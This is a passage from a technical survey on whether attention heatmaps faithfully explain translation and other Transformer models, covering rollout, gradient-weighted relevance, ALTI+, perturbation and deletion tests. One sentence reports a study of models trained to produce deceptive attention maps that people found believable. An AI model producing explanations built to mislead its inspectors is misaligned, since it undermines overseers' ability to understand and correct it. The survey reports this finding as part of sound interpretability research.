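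The Zambian feature at "a" came from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word in the text related to Zambia. An earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features into the vector at "a", where the later head read them.

An accurate heatmap of the later head would still make "Ivory" look related to an indefinite article. A reader would also need a heatmap of the earlier head and to know what that head had written. The explanation is incomplete. A median of 0.27 is well below 0.87, so something besides a mismatch of countries must have strengthened the original link. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head, and many of its other examples don't clearly fit the pattern. The country swaps also tested only the "Ivory" end. Switching off the earlier head would test its role more directly.

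Translation encoders have several layers that could move information between words before cross-attention begins. A line from an output word to a comma or an article may therefore reflect useful information from another word, so designers shouldn't dismiss it as noise just because it looks senseless.

The same head can also do unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues re-examined an early-layer head that researchers had previously studied for its role in measuring line width, for which it attends from each line break to an earlier one. On a broader range of text, it did two other things:

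- It linked the halves of a year, such as "776" to "1" in 1776.
- It linked the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The vectors inside the head formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are only superficially similar. Even the apparent rule for years had an unexpected limit, as the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Someone who chose this head from examples of wrapped text and labelled its lines "line width" would mislabel many of them on other texts.

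### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also prove that a head's output often doesn't determine its weights. When there are more words than entries in a value vector, some value vectors are combinations of others, so weight can move between words without changing that output.

Suppose three words have one-entry value vectors of 1, 2 and 3:

| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 2.0 |
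| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 2.0 |

The heatmaps disagree about whether the middle word was negligible or dominant, but the rest of the model receives the same number each time.

With n words and value vectors of d entries, the weights can move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. The formula subtracts 1 because the weights must still sum to 1. Value vectors in BERT's heads have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens allows at least 63 such directions. The new weights also can't be negative, but softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions is always possible.

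This problem affects speech models more than translation models. The original Transformer and NLLB-200 also have 64 entries in each head's value vectors, so the argument doesn't apply to a sentence of 20 or 30 tokens unless its value vectors happen to be linear combinations of one another. Whisper's heads are the same size, but it turns its 30-second window into 1,500 encoder vectors, so a head's weights over them can change in at least 1,435 independent directions without changing its output.

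Concentrated rows may also have very little room to change without altering the output. With values of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first weight must stay between 0.97 and 0.985 to keep the output the same. A model also can't produce every possible row, because its weights come from dot products of queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticises Brunner and colleagues for ignoring the size of the key vector, which also affects whether the weights are identifiable.

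The model did use the saved weights, but the proof undermines the idea that its output depended on those particular weights, since other rows of weights would have produced the same output.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that can't affect the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, all three rows reduce to 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. When they applied this to BERT, the peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared. But effective attention is awkward to draw because its values can be negative and needn't sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose values form a probability distribution again.

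### Weighting by vector length

Kobayashi and colleagues correct for the size of the value vectors by replacing the weight α with the length of the vector that the word adds to the head's output:

‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x is the vector at the source position, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the output projection. To combine several heads, the method adds their vectors for a word and then measures the length of the sum, so vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

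They tested the correction on German-to-English translation, measuring the alignment error rate in the best layer, averaged over five training runs. The error rate fell from 0.477 to 0.414 when each row was matched to the word produced, and from 0.298 to 0.250 when each row was matched to the word just read.

Most of the gain came from reducing the influence of sinks. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had lowered the first figure further just by setting the weights on the closing tokens to zero, so accounting for the lengths of ordinary words' vectors may do little to improve alignment.

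Length doesn't reflect direction. If two words add (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each contribution has length 1, but they cancel out. Length also includes whatever the value vectors have in common. If two words have value vectors of (10, 1) and (10, −1), both are about 10 long, but the first entry of the context vector is 10 however the head divides its weight between them, so attention affects only the second entry.

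The correction doesn't solve the identifiability problem either. In the example with values of 1, 2 and 3, both rows produce the same output, but the first gives contributions of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, and the second gives 0.49, 0.04 and 1.47. The method also covers only one layer at a time, so it doesn't show which words had already mixed into x.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, address the mixing with rollout, the method whose maps Ayyar and colleagues filtered. From each layer's head-averaged matrix W, they compute

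A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix. It stands for the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the attention step unchanged. Multiplying the matrices A of successive layers gives the rollout.

Suppose that in each of two encoder layers, "cat" gives 0.8 of its attention to "black" and 0.2 to itself, while "black" attends only to itself. If the residual connection counts for half of each layer's output, the vector at "cat" is 0.4 "black" and 0.6 "cat" after one layer. After the second, the share of "black" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the decoder gives 0.90 of its cross-attention to the position of "cat" and 0.10 to that of "black", then tracing the shares back to the input words gives "black" 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.64 ≈ 0.68 and "cat" only 0.32.

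Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the model's prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation between attention and these changes was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. However, raw weights from the first layer reached 0.69, nearly as high as rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared attention with gradients instead, and the last-layer correlation was only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

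Rollout ignores the value vectors, so it counts the full attention weight on a sink token even when that token's value vector adds almost nothing. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks between attention steps and assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. For these reasons, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for what happens to the model's internal vectors. Abnar and Zuidema designed the method for encoders and warn that it would favour early tokens in a decoder, because the mask hides later ones.

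### Gradients for encoder-decoder models

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended this approach to cross-attention and made it depend on the output. They multiply each weight by its gradient, which says how quickly the score of a chosen output would rise if that weight increased. They then set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

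Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A × A)

Suppose three heads give a source word weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, with gradients of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0. The products are 0.09, 0.60 and −0.50. With the negative product set to zero, the average is (0.09 + 0.60 + 0)/3 = 0.23. The head with the largest weight adds little to this average because the output hardly depends on that weight. An attention sink with a value vector near zero also gets a low score, since giving it more weight barely changes the output.

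The method keeps a running table of relevance for the encoder, R_ee, another for the decoder, R_dd, and a third, R_de, that links the two. Each self-attention layer in the encoder updates R_ee to R_ee + Ā R_ee, much as rollout would. Each cross-attention layer updates the link table:

R_de ← R_de + R̄_ddᵀ Ā R̄_ee

The bars on R_dd and R_ee mean that they are normalised. Multiplying by the encoder's table traces each cross-attention link back to the input positions that contributed to the linked encoder state.

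Ding and colleagues' objection to raw weights does not apply to these maps, because "to" and "dark" could each have their own map for the same output step.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on images, not translation. They used DETR, an encoder-decoder model that draws boxes around objects, and turned the relevance maps into outlines to compare with human-drawn outlines. Even with a lenient standard for a match, the average precision was 13.1, against 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. This comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a model may recognise an object partly from its background.

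A deletion test on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images and also uses cross-attention, gives better evidence. The team removed the words of each question in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster. The area was 21.6 with their method, 32.6 with raw attention and 39.3 with rollout. The results were closer together for image regions, at 51.1, 54.2 and 57.2 respectively.

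Setting negative products to zero hides any word that counted against the chosen output. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, kept the negative values in an image classifier, which worked well for separating two objects in the same picture but poorly when there was only one. A gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change, so it can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a word.

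### ALTI+ and the words already written

A translation decoder also draws on the words it has already written, which a plot of cross-attention doesn't show. ALTI+, a method proposed by Ferrando and colleagues, measures how much the source words and the words already written each contribute to a prediction.

They first rewrite the result of an attention step, including the residual connection and the normalisation that follows, as a sum of vectors, one for each contributor (plus a constant). The closer a contributor's vector T is to the total y, the larger its share:

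share ∝ max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T‖)

Here the length of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose the total is (3, 1), which has a length of 4, and two words supply (4, 1) and (−1, 0). The first word's vector is at a distance of 1 from the total, so its score is 4 − 1 = 3. The second is at a distance of 5, which is more than 4, so its score is zero. Vector length alone, which Kobayashi and colleagues use, would give the second word about a fifth of the contribution, although its vector points away from the total.

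In cross-attention, the decoder's own state, which carries information about the words already generated, also contributes to the output. ALTI+ traces this state's share back to those words through the decoder's self-attention, and traces the source's share back to the source words through the encoder. It then combines the layers by multiplication, as rollout does.

In the fifth of six decoder layers, the shares for the encoder positions gave an alignment error rate of 0.388, compared with 0.414 for vector lengths. The full method also detects dependencies between output words, which a cross-attention heatmap cannot show. In one translation from Spanish, "Williams" relied on the preceding "Mr." and "into" relied on "introducing".

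Ferrando and colleagues also used ALTI+ to study sinks. In almost every layer, the decoder's own share of the result was larger when the end marker received more weight. They conclude that the model uses the marker to skip the source, as the earlier noise experiment had suggested. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because weight on an empty token leaves less for the source words and so raises the decoder's share.

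The team also provoked hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source, by inserting an unknown-word marker into the output so far, and the source's share dropped markedly. It was also unusually low when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data. A translator would probably find this total more useful than any single line, since a low total could show that a fluent sentence has little basis in the original.

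ALTI+ omits the decoder's feed-forward networks and the final step that turns the decoder's state into word probabilities. It therefore can't explain why "to" scored higher than "dark", because both candidates come from the same state. It also sets an opposing contributor's share to zero, much as Chefer and colleagues do with negative products.

### Pruning by contribution instead of weight

Hiding connections by contribution is better than hiding them by weight when a view is meant to show which words contributed to an output word. The total length of the hidden contributions limits how much removing them could change the head's output, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. The total hidden weight gives no such limit unless the lengths of the value vectors are also known. In the table at the start of this section, hiding every contribution below 0.15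 removes only word A and changes the output by at most 0.07, while hiding every weight below 0.15 removes word C, whose contribution has length 0.50.

This limit holds only if the other weights stay unchanged. In Mirzanejad's four-word example, the words' contributions are 0.80, −0.20, 0.20 and 1.35. Keeping only the two largest, from words 1 and 4, gives the full result of 2.15 because the other two cancel out. Rescaling the weights of words 1 and 4 to sum to 1 raises the result to 3.07. A view that prunes by contribution should therefore not rescale the remaining weights.

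The width of each line should show the same quantity used to choose which lines to hide. If width showed weight but lines were hidden based on contribution, a word with a weight of 0.70 might have no line while a word with a weight of 0.10 had a thin one, and the picture would seem broken. The caption should call the quantity "contribution" and name the method used to measure it, since vector lengths and ALTI+ can rank the same words differently.

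Pruning by contribution removes most lines to empty sinks, but those lines can be a sign that the model made little use of the source. Printing the source's total share of the contribution, computed with ALTI+, beside each output word would show this directly.

Weights are still the right choice for studying attention itself, for example to find sinks or to compare heads before and after training. They are also easier to obtain, because contributions require the value vectors and output projection of every head, and ALTI+ also needs the internal states of every layer. A tool could draw contributions by default and show the weights when the reader points at a word.

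The argument for using contributions instead of weights is based mainly on the arithmetic within one head, but later layers may discard a long vector or amplify a short one. The translation results mostly measure agreement with human alignments. To choose between hiding connections with low weights and hiding those with small contributions, a designer can remove the same number from the model under each rule and check which removal changes the word probabilities less.

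## Testing whether the weights drive the output

Researchers can test an attention heatmap by changing the weights during a run and recording whether the output changes. If a translation model still produces the same word after they shift its attention to a different source word, the original heatmap is a doubtful explanation of that word. These tests started a debate about text classifiers in 2019, and the first ones on translation models followed within the year.

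### The dispute over text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined recurrent models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. One model rated a film review as negative, with strong attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, notably "was", left the rest of the model unchanged and got the same prediction. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for it. Attention weights also correlated poorly with how much deleting each word changed the output, with average rank correlations from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the data.

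In the same year, Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever the encoder has already mixed into those vectors. In classifiers that attend to the sentences of a document, they set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others. This changed the predicted class in 9 to 14 per cent of documents, compared with 2 to 5 per cent when they removed a random weight. The largest weight therefore mattered more than a random one but seldom determined the class by itself, probably because several sentences often point to the same class. Removing vectors in order of their gradients often changed the class sooner than removing them in order of attention.

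Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to altering the weights. A model computes its weights with a component trained with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace picked new weights for each text separately. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. For a film review of 179 words, a yes-or-no classifier combines 179 numbers into one, so many combinations will produce the same answer.

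Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. They then trained a rival model to make similar predictions with different attention, and tested saved weights in a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On hospital records of possible diabetes, the simpler model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the rival's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. On records of anaemia, however, the rival's weights scored about the same as the originals (0.932 and 0.931). The experiment shows that attention weights often contain useful information about which words matter, but their usefulness to a second model isn't evidence that the first relied on those words.

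Later studies found that the result depends on the task and the training, but they don't settle how attention behaves in translation. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that alternative weights were harder to find after training that ties each encoder vector more closely to its own word. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method failed to produce alternative weights for question answering or sentence inference. By contrast, *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained to produce deceptive attention maps that people found believable.

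### Why translation needs its own tests

A classifier chooses one label from a short list, while a translation model chooses each word from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The decoder also uses the words it has already generated. If an output word stays the same when the attention weights change, the model may have found the same information elsewhere in the source, or it may not have needed the source at that step. For example, a decoder can predict "gentlemen" after "ladies and" regardless of its attention weights.

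Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about unnecessary attention has little force here. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, set every weight in a German-English model to zero. None of its content words survived, and only 9 per cent of its function words did, all of them commas. (Function words, such as "the" and "is", have little meaning of their own. Moradi and colleagues also counted punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker in this group.)

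Moradi and colleagues altered one step at a time and kept the original translation as the history for every other step, so that a changed word would not affect later ones.

### Words that survive altered attention

The model was recurrent, with one set of attention weights per output word. In one example, it translated "verfügbar" as "accessible", with most of its attention on "verfügbar". When the researchers removed that attention and gave the largest weight to "alle" (all), the model still wrote "accessible".

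They repeated such changes for all 139,465 tokens in the translated test set, 68 per cent of which were function words. The table shows how many words stayed the same.

| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them, moving the largest | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
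| Keep only the largest, raised to 1 | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the largest and spread the rest evenly | 86% | 86% |

The model would have produced the same word with a very different row of weights for about two thirds of the function words and a fifth of the content words. These are minimum figures, because the team tried only three alternatives for each row.

The end-of-sentence marker survived in 94 per cent of cases. A heatmap is therefore very little help in explaining why a translation stopped, which matters because stopping too early is a common reason for missing text. Many of the surviving content words belong to stock phrases. "Thank" survived in 83 per cent of cases, "course" in 87 and "states" in 73. The last two presumably survived because the decoder had often just written "of" or "united".

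The last two rows of the table show how pruning affects the output. Keeping only the strongest connection preserved 83 per cent of the content words, so a pruned view with one line per output word would usually include enough of the source for the model to choose the same content word. Only 71 per cent of function words were preserved, but this rose to 86 per cent when the remaining weight was spread evenly over the sentence. For function words, the model seems to rely on general information from the whole source, which is hard to show with a few lines.

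### A faithfulness score for translation

In a second study, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned these experiments into a score. An output word passes a test if it changes when the weights change, and the score is

F = (output words that pass every test) / (all output words)

The tests again remove the largest weight, make the weights equal, or shuffle them. A word fails if the model still chooses it without the attention that supposedly explains it. In one Czech sentence about Moore's law, the model attended to "sto" (hundred) when it wrote "century", but still wrote "century" with no attention on "sto". Moradi and colleagues present F as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, and it uses no human alignments.

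They then trained models to score higher. The usual training loss rewards a high probability for the correct translation. To this they added

log p(ŷ | source, altered weights)

where ŷ is the word the model chose with its original weights. Training lowers the total loss, so the extra term rewards the model when its original word becomes improbable under altered weights. If the word keeps a probability of 0.60, the term is −0.51. If the probability falls to 0.10, the term is −2.30, which is better. The team capped the reward at 2.5, equivalent to a probability of about 0.08, because otherwise the model could gain without limit by making the word ever less likely. They also had to train the model normally first, since it learned poorly when the extra term was there from the start.

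The Czech-English model learned from about 101,000 sentence pairs. The table gives the percentage of words that passed each test, before and after the extra training.

| Test | Content, ordinary | Content, extra term | Function, ordinary | Function, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the largest | 83 | 91 | 46 | 83 |
| Equal weights | 90 | 99 | 48 | 98 |
| Shuffle | 94 | 98 | 64 | 98 |
| All three | 78 | 89 | 33 | 82 |

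The German-English results were nearly the same, with content words rising from 76 to 89 per cent and function words from 32 to 86. The BLEU score, which measures translation quality, rose from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German, averaged over three training runs. The comparison was fair in that the ordinary models also received additional training.

Moradi and colleagues suggest that the extra term stops the decoder from relying too heavily on the words it has already generated. Their examples fit this explanation. The ordinary model translated a German phrase as "hundreds of miles away from north america", though the source mentions only the north. The retrained model left out "america".

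A breakdown by part of speech supports the same conclusion. In the ordinary Czech-English model, numerals scored highest at 79 per cent and particles lowest at 17, which makes sense because a decoder can seldom guess a number from the preceding words. But the breakdown is harder to trust because no part of speech in the retrained model scored above 86 per cent, although content words as a whole scored 89. The figures for individual parts of speech and for content words probably come from different versions of the model or different ways of counting.

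### Sharper heatmaps were not more faithful

A heatmap with one bright cell per row looks more decisive than a blurred one, so it is tempting to think that concentrated attention is also more faithful. Moradi and colleagues tested this by training another model with a penalty on entropy, which pushes each row towards a single word. They measured the result with normalised entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

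where pᵢ are the weights in a row and N is the number of source words. It is 0 if one word has all the weight and 1 if the weights are equal.

| Czech-English model | Normalised entropy | Content words passing | Function words passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.23 | 78% | 33% |
| Entropy penalty | 0.11 | 73% | 33% |
| Faithfulness term | 0.27 | 89% | 82% |

The penalty halved the entropy without raising either faithfulness score. For scale, in a twenty-word sentence where one word has most of the weight and the others share the rest equally, raising the top weight from 0.89 to 0.95 lowers the normalised entropy from about 0.22 to 0.12. The model with the best faithfulness scores had slightly more diffuse attention than the ordinary model.

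In German-English the penalty also halved the entropy, from 0.29 to 0.14, and left the scores at 76 and 33 per cent. The scores probably stayed the same because the penalty changes what the context vector contains but not how much the decoder uses it. A decoder that can predict the next word from its own output will ignore a sharp context vector as easily as a blurred one. These results are good evidence against choosing a layer, head or model because its heatmap looks crisp, though they don't cover models that replace softmax with a function that returns exact zeros.

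### How much a passed test proves

The shuffling test is weak because it gives each word several chances to pass. In the 2021 study, Moradi and colleagues reshuffled the weights several times until the output changed, so a word failed only if it stayed the same after every shuffle. If a single shuffle changes a word with a probability of 0.3, five shuffles will change it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. The test was the easiest to pass. Moradi (2020), in *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, adds that a shuffle often puts most of the weight on an irrelevant word, which feeds misleading noise to the decoder.

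Repeating the shuffle may not have mattered much. The 2019 study describes a single shuffle, which changed 94 per cent of content words and 67 per cent of function words in German-English, compared with 93 and 64 per cent in 2021. The combined score also depends mainly on the two harder tests. Still, a fixed number of shuffles would be easier to interpret.

Altering the weights may also give the decoder input unlike its training data. The unaltered model usually puts most of its attention on one word, so equal weights over twenty words give the decoder an average of twenty vectors, unlike almost anything it received in training. It may then write a different word simply because its input makes no sense. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights after each removal for a similar reason, since otherwise the vector shrinks towards zero. If the output word stays the same despite the nonsensical input,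 the model didn't need its original attention at that step. A changed word is weaker evidence, because the change could have several causes.

An output that stays the same when the largest attention weight is removed may still depend on the source. The encoder may have copied the word's meaning into neighbouring positions, or, in a Transformer, the weight may have been on a token with a tiny value vector, so that removing it changed almost nothing.

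Counting changed words is also cruder than comparing probabilities. Serrano and Smith warned that it would be too coarse for translation, because there are so many possible words that almost anything might change the choice. In a near tie, like the one between "to" and "dark", a trivial disturbance can change the word, while a drop in a word's probability from 0.95 to 0.50 isn't counted if that word is still the most likely.

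These tests can show that the decoder needs the vector at a position, but not that the vector represents the word printed beside it. The German-English model described by Koehn and Knowles, whose attention was always one word off, would probably pass them easily. Its decoder did retrieve information from the positions with the largest weights, so removing those weights would change the output. Yet a reader of its heatmap would link nearly every English word to the wrong German one.

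The retrained models were scored with the same tests used to train them, so a decoder could learn to change its output whenever the weights look abnormal, without making more use of the highlighted word. Training on one test did improve results on the others. Training with shuffled weights alone raised the share of function words passing the equal-weights test from 48 to 97 per cent. This rules out narrow memorisation, but not a general tendency to react to disturbed attention, because every test takes weight away from the same word. The improvement in translations, such as the removal of "america", is better evidence of a real change, though it consists of a few examples and a small rise in BLEU.

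Moradi and colleagues have reasonable replies to some of this. They never claim that attention is either faithful or not, and they note that anyone who doesn't want function words to depend on the source can leave them out of the extra term. That option seems sensible. If an ordinary model writes "the" because of the preceding English words, a low score for "the" is accurate. Training to raise that score produces a different model, whose heatmap may be more informative, but it doesn't make the original model's heatmap any more informative.

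Both studies used recurrent models with a single head. Moradi and colleagues expected larger models to score worse, because a stronger decoder is better at guessing the next word. The 78 and 33 per cent figures therefore can't be assumed to hold for a Transformer with 192 cross-attention heads. A new study would benefit from Serrano and Smith's control, which compares removing the largest weight with removing another one.

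### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests leave the weights to the model and remove parts of the input instead. They begin with a set R of source words that the picture marks as important, such as the two with the largest weights. For an output word y and a source sentence x, with the words already written held fixed, the usual measures are:

- comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without R)
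- sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | only R)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should make the model's output worse. Sufficiency should be low, because the model should do nearly as well with only those words as with the whole sentence.

Suppose a model is translating "Er hat gestern mit ihr gesprochen" and has written "He" so far. Its next word is "spoke", and the two source words with the most attention are "gesprochen" and "hat". The table shows this example alongside another, in which the model has written "Ladies and" so far. All the probabilities are invented.

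| Source words available | Probability of "spoke" | Probability of "gentlemen" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| All but the top two | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Only the top two | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| **Comprehensiveness** | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| **Sufficiency** | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The source as a whole raises the probability of "spoke" by 0.75, and the top two words alone account for 0.65 of that. It raises the probability of "gentlemen" by only 0.03, so no picture of source words could explain much of that prediction. Judged by sufficiency alone, the picture for "gentlemen" would still look better than the one for "spoke", because any two source words, or none, would be sufficient for "gentlemen". The fourth row is therefore necessary for sequence models, and less so for classifiers.

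A control is just as important for comprehensiveness. If removing two random words lowered the probability of "spoke" by 0.20, from 0.80 to 0.60, only the other 0.35 of the original drop could be attributed to the attention weights.

The experimenter also has to decide where to delete. Removing "gesprochen" from the sentence keeps it out of the encoder altogether, which tests whether the model needed the word. Blocking attention to its position leaves any traces of it in the neighbouring vectors, which tests whether the model needed the connection in the picture. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, block attention to regions of an image by setting their scores to minus infinity in every layer and head, so that softmax shares the weight among the remaining positions. They measure the effect as

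Δ = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x with the region blocked)

In the example, removing the top two words would have an effect of log(0.80/0.25), or 1.16, on "spoke" and 0.02 on "gentlemen". Adding the effects on successive words gives the effect on a whole phrase.

Deletion also produces unfamiliar inputs. A German sentence without its verb is ungrammatical, so the model's output may change because of the bad grammar as well as the missing information. The random control helps with this too, since it also damages the sentence.

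### Learning which heads to trust

Deleting words one at a time is slow because each deletion requires another run of the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose a faster method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). They delete random sets of tokens from training examples, record the effect on the output, and give each attention head a coefficient so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts those effects. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights and the saved coefficients.

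Suppose one head gives "dunkel" a weight of 0.70 and the full stop 0.10, while a second head gives "dunkel" 0.05 and the full stop 0.90. The plain average favours the full stop by 0.50 to 0.375. If the deletions show that the second head hardly matters, the two heads might get coefficients of 1.0 and 0.1, and the weighted scores would then be 0.705 for "dunkel" and 0.19 for the full stop.

The results were about as reliable as running deletions on every example, at a fraction of the cost, even where averaging all the heads was quite inaccurate. Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to language models that reason about images. They trained on 2,000 examples and then compared predicted with measured effects of blocking image regions. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task, the scores were:

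| Method | Agreement with measured effects | Seconds per ten output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Average of all heads | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Learned combination | 0.72 | 0.024 |

(Relevance propagation traces a prediction back through the network.) The random scores reach 0.31, probably because any set of positive scores reflects how many regions a test blocks. Plain averaging does only a little better, so it is a poor guide to what these models used. The learned combination shows that the individual heads still contain much of the missing information.

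Choosing heads by these coefficients is sounder than looking for neat alignments, because the coefficients come from changes in the output. But each head gets a single coefficient for all texts, even though Luger and colleagues found heads that serve unrelated functions in different texts. Kang and colleagues trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, so their coefficients may be less reliable for tracing errors. Neither study covers the cross-attention of a translation model, and using the method there would require new deletions. A picture made this way shows predicted effects, so a caption that calls them attention weights would be inaccurate.

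### Masking what an image model attends to

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports a deletion test on a model that answers questions about images. The model breaks each question into parts and uses a small added module to find the visual evidence for each part. It correctly answered 83.8 per cent of questions about fine visual details. Masking random image regions lowered this to 77.7 per cent, while masking the same number of the most-attended regions lowered it to 36.5 per cent.

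The difference of 41 percentage points shows that the module's attention finds regions the model needs, but it is weaker evidence that the answers depended on that attention. The questions often concern a small object, and hiding the object would ruin the answer however the model had found it. Any method that located the object, including a separate object detector, would pass the same test. One could check the module itself by hiding the regions from it alone and leaving the full image available to the rest of the model.

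Zhu and colleagues also rewarded the module during training when its attention matched that of another vision model. Cross-attention in an ordinary translation model isn't trained this way, so the result shouldn't be used as evidence that its weights drive the output.

### Giving one model's attention to another

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, used an evaluation closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They took maps of the links between source and output words from a trained translation model, kept only the strongest link in each row, and built the maps into new models trained from scratch. If a map captures what matters for translation, the new model should translate better.

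One study compared cross-attention with gradient saliency and with value zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the model's internal vectors change. It also included maps made without a translation model, by linking source and output words with the same part of speech. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Map given to the new model | French-English | Spanish-Italian | German-English | English-Danish |
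|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Saliency | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| Attention | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Value zeroing | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Same part of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |

Attention maps raised the score by 5.6 to 24.7 points, which would be a very large improvement for a translation system. But the maps leaked information about the answer, because each came from a source sentence paired with its translation, and the new models needed them during testing as well as training. The part-of-speech maps show this, since they outperformed every other map for French and Spanish even though they can't reflect any model's reasoning.

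The experiment thus measures how much a map reveals about the translation, not how faithful it is to the model, so a poor score doesn't make saliency unfaithful. The overlap between the methods' maps is a more useful finding. When attention maps were compared with value-zeroing maps, 57 to 67 per cent of the links in one also appeared in the other. By the same kind of measure, attention and saliency maps shared only 22 to 25 per cent, so someone who drew both for the same sentence would often see different links.

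### An algorithm suggested by cross-attention

In one mathematical study, researchers could check exactly what they had inferred from an attention visualisation. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a very small encoder-decoder Transformer, with one layer and one head on each side, to compute the zeta map, a known rule that turns each Dyck path into another. A Dyck path is a sequence of equal numbers of up-steps (1) and down-steps (0) that never falls below its starting level.

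Heatmaps of the cross-attention showed that the decoder attended first to the highest parts of the path, did not attend to the up-steps, and often moved from one down-step to the next. The team used this pattern to derive a procedure that starts at the highest peaks and works outwards and downwards, one level at a time, writing down the steps at each level from right to left. For the path 110100, both peaks are at level 2 and give 11. The next level gives 001 and the last gives 0, so the result is 110010.

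Huang and colleagues proved that this procedure always gives the same result as the zeta map, apart from a convention about reading the path backwards. The proof covers paths of every length, although the model they studied had seen only one. It doesn't depend on the heatmaps, so it would still hold if the team had misread them but arrived at the same procedure.

Whether the model itself follows the procedure is much less certain. Huang and colleagues say that it seems to run a "fuzzy" version. A linear readout recovered each position's level from the encoder's vectors with 84 per cent accuracy, which shows that the information was available but not that the decoder used it. Their stress test blocked attention to all up-steps and barely reduced the model's accuracy, but the heatmaps had already shown almost no attention there, so blocking it could hardly have made a difference. The test also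 cannot rule out that the encoder had copied what the decoder needed from the up-steps into the down-steps. A much more direct test would block the particular down-steps that should come next under the procedure and compare the damage with that from blocking other down-steps.

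## Models trained to use fewer connections

Hiding weak connections changes only the drawing, so a pruned view of softmax attention always leaves out some weight. Developers can instead change the model so that it gives most input words a weight of exactly zero, which allows a drawing of its weights to be both sparse and complete. The evidence on whether such weights are also a better guide to what the output depended on is much less encouraging.

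### Sparsemax and entmax

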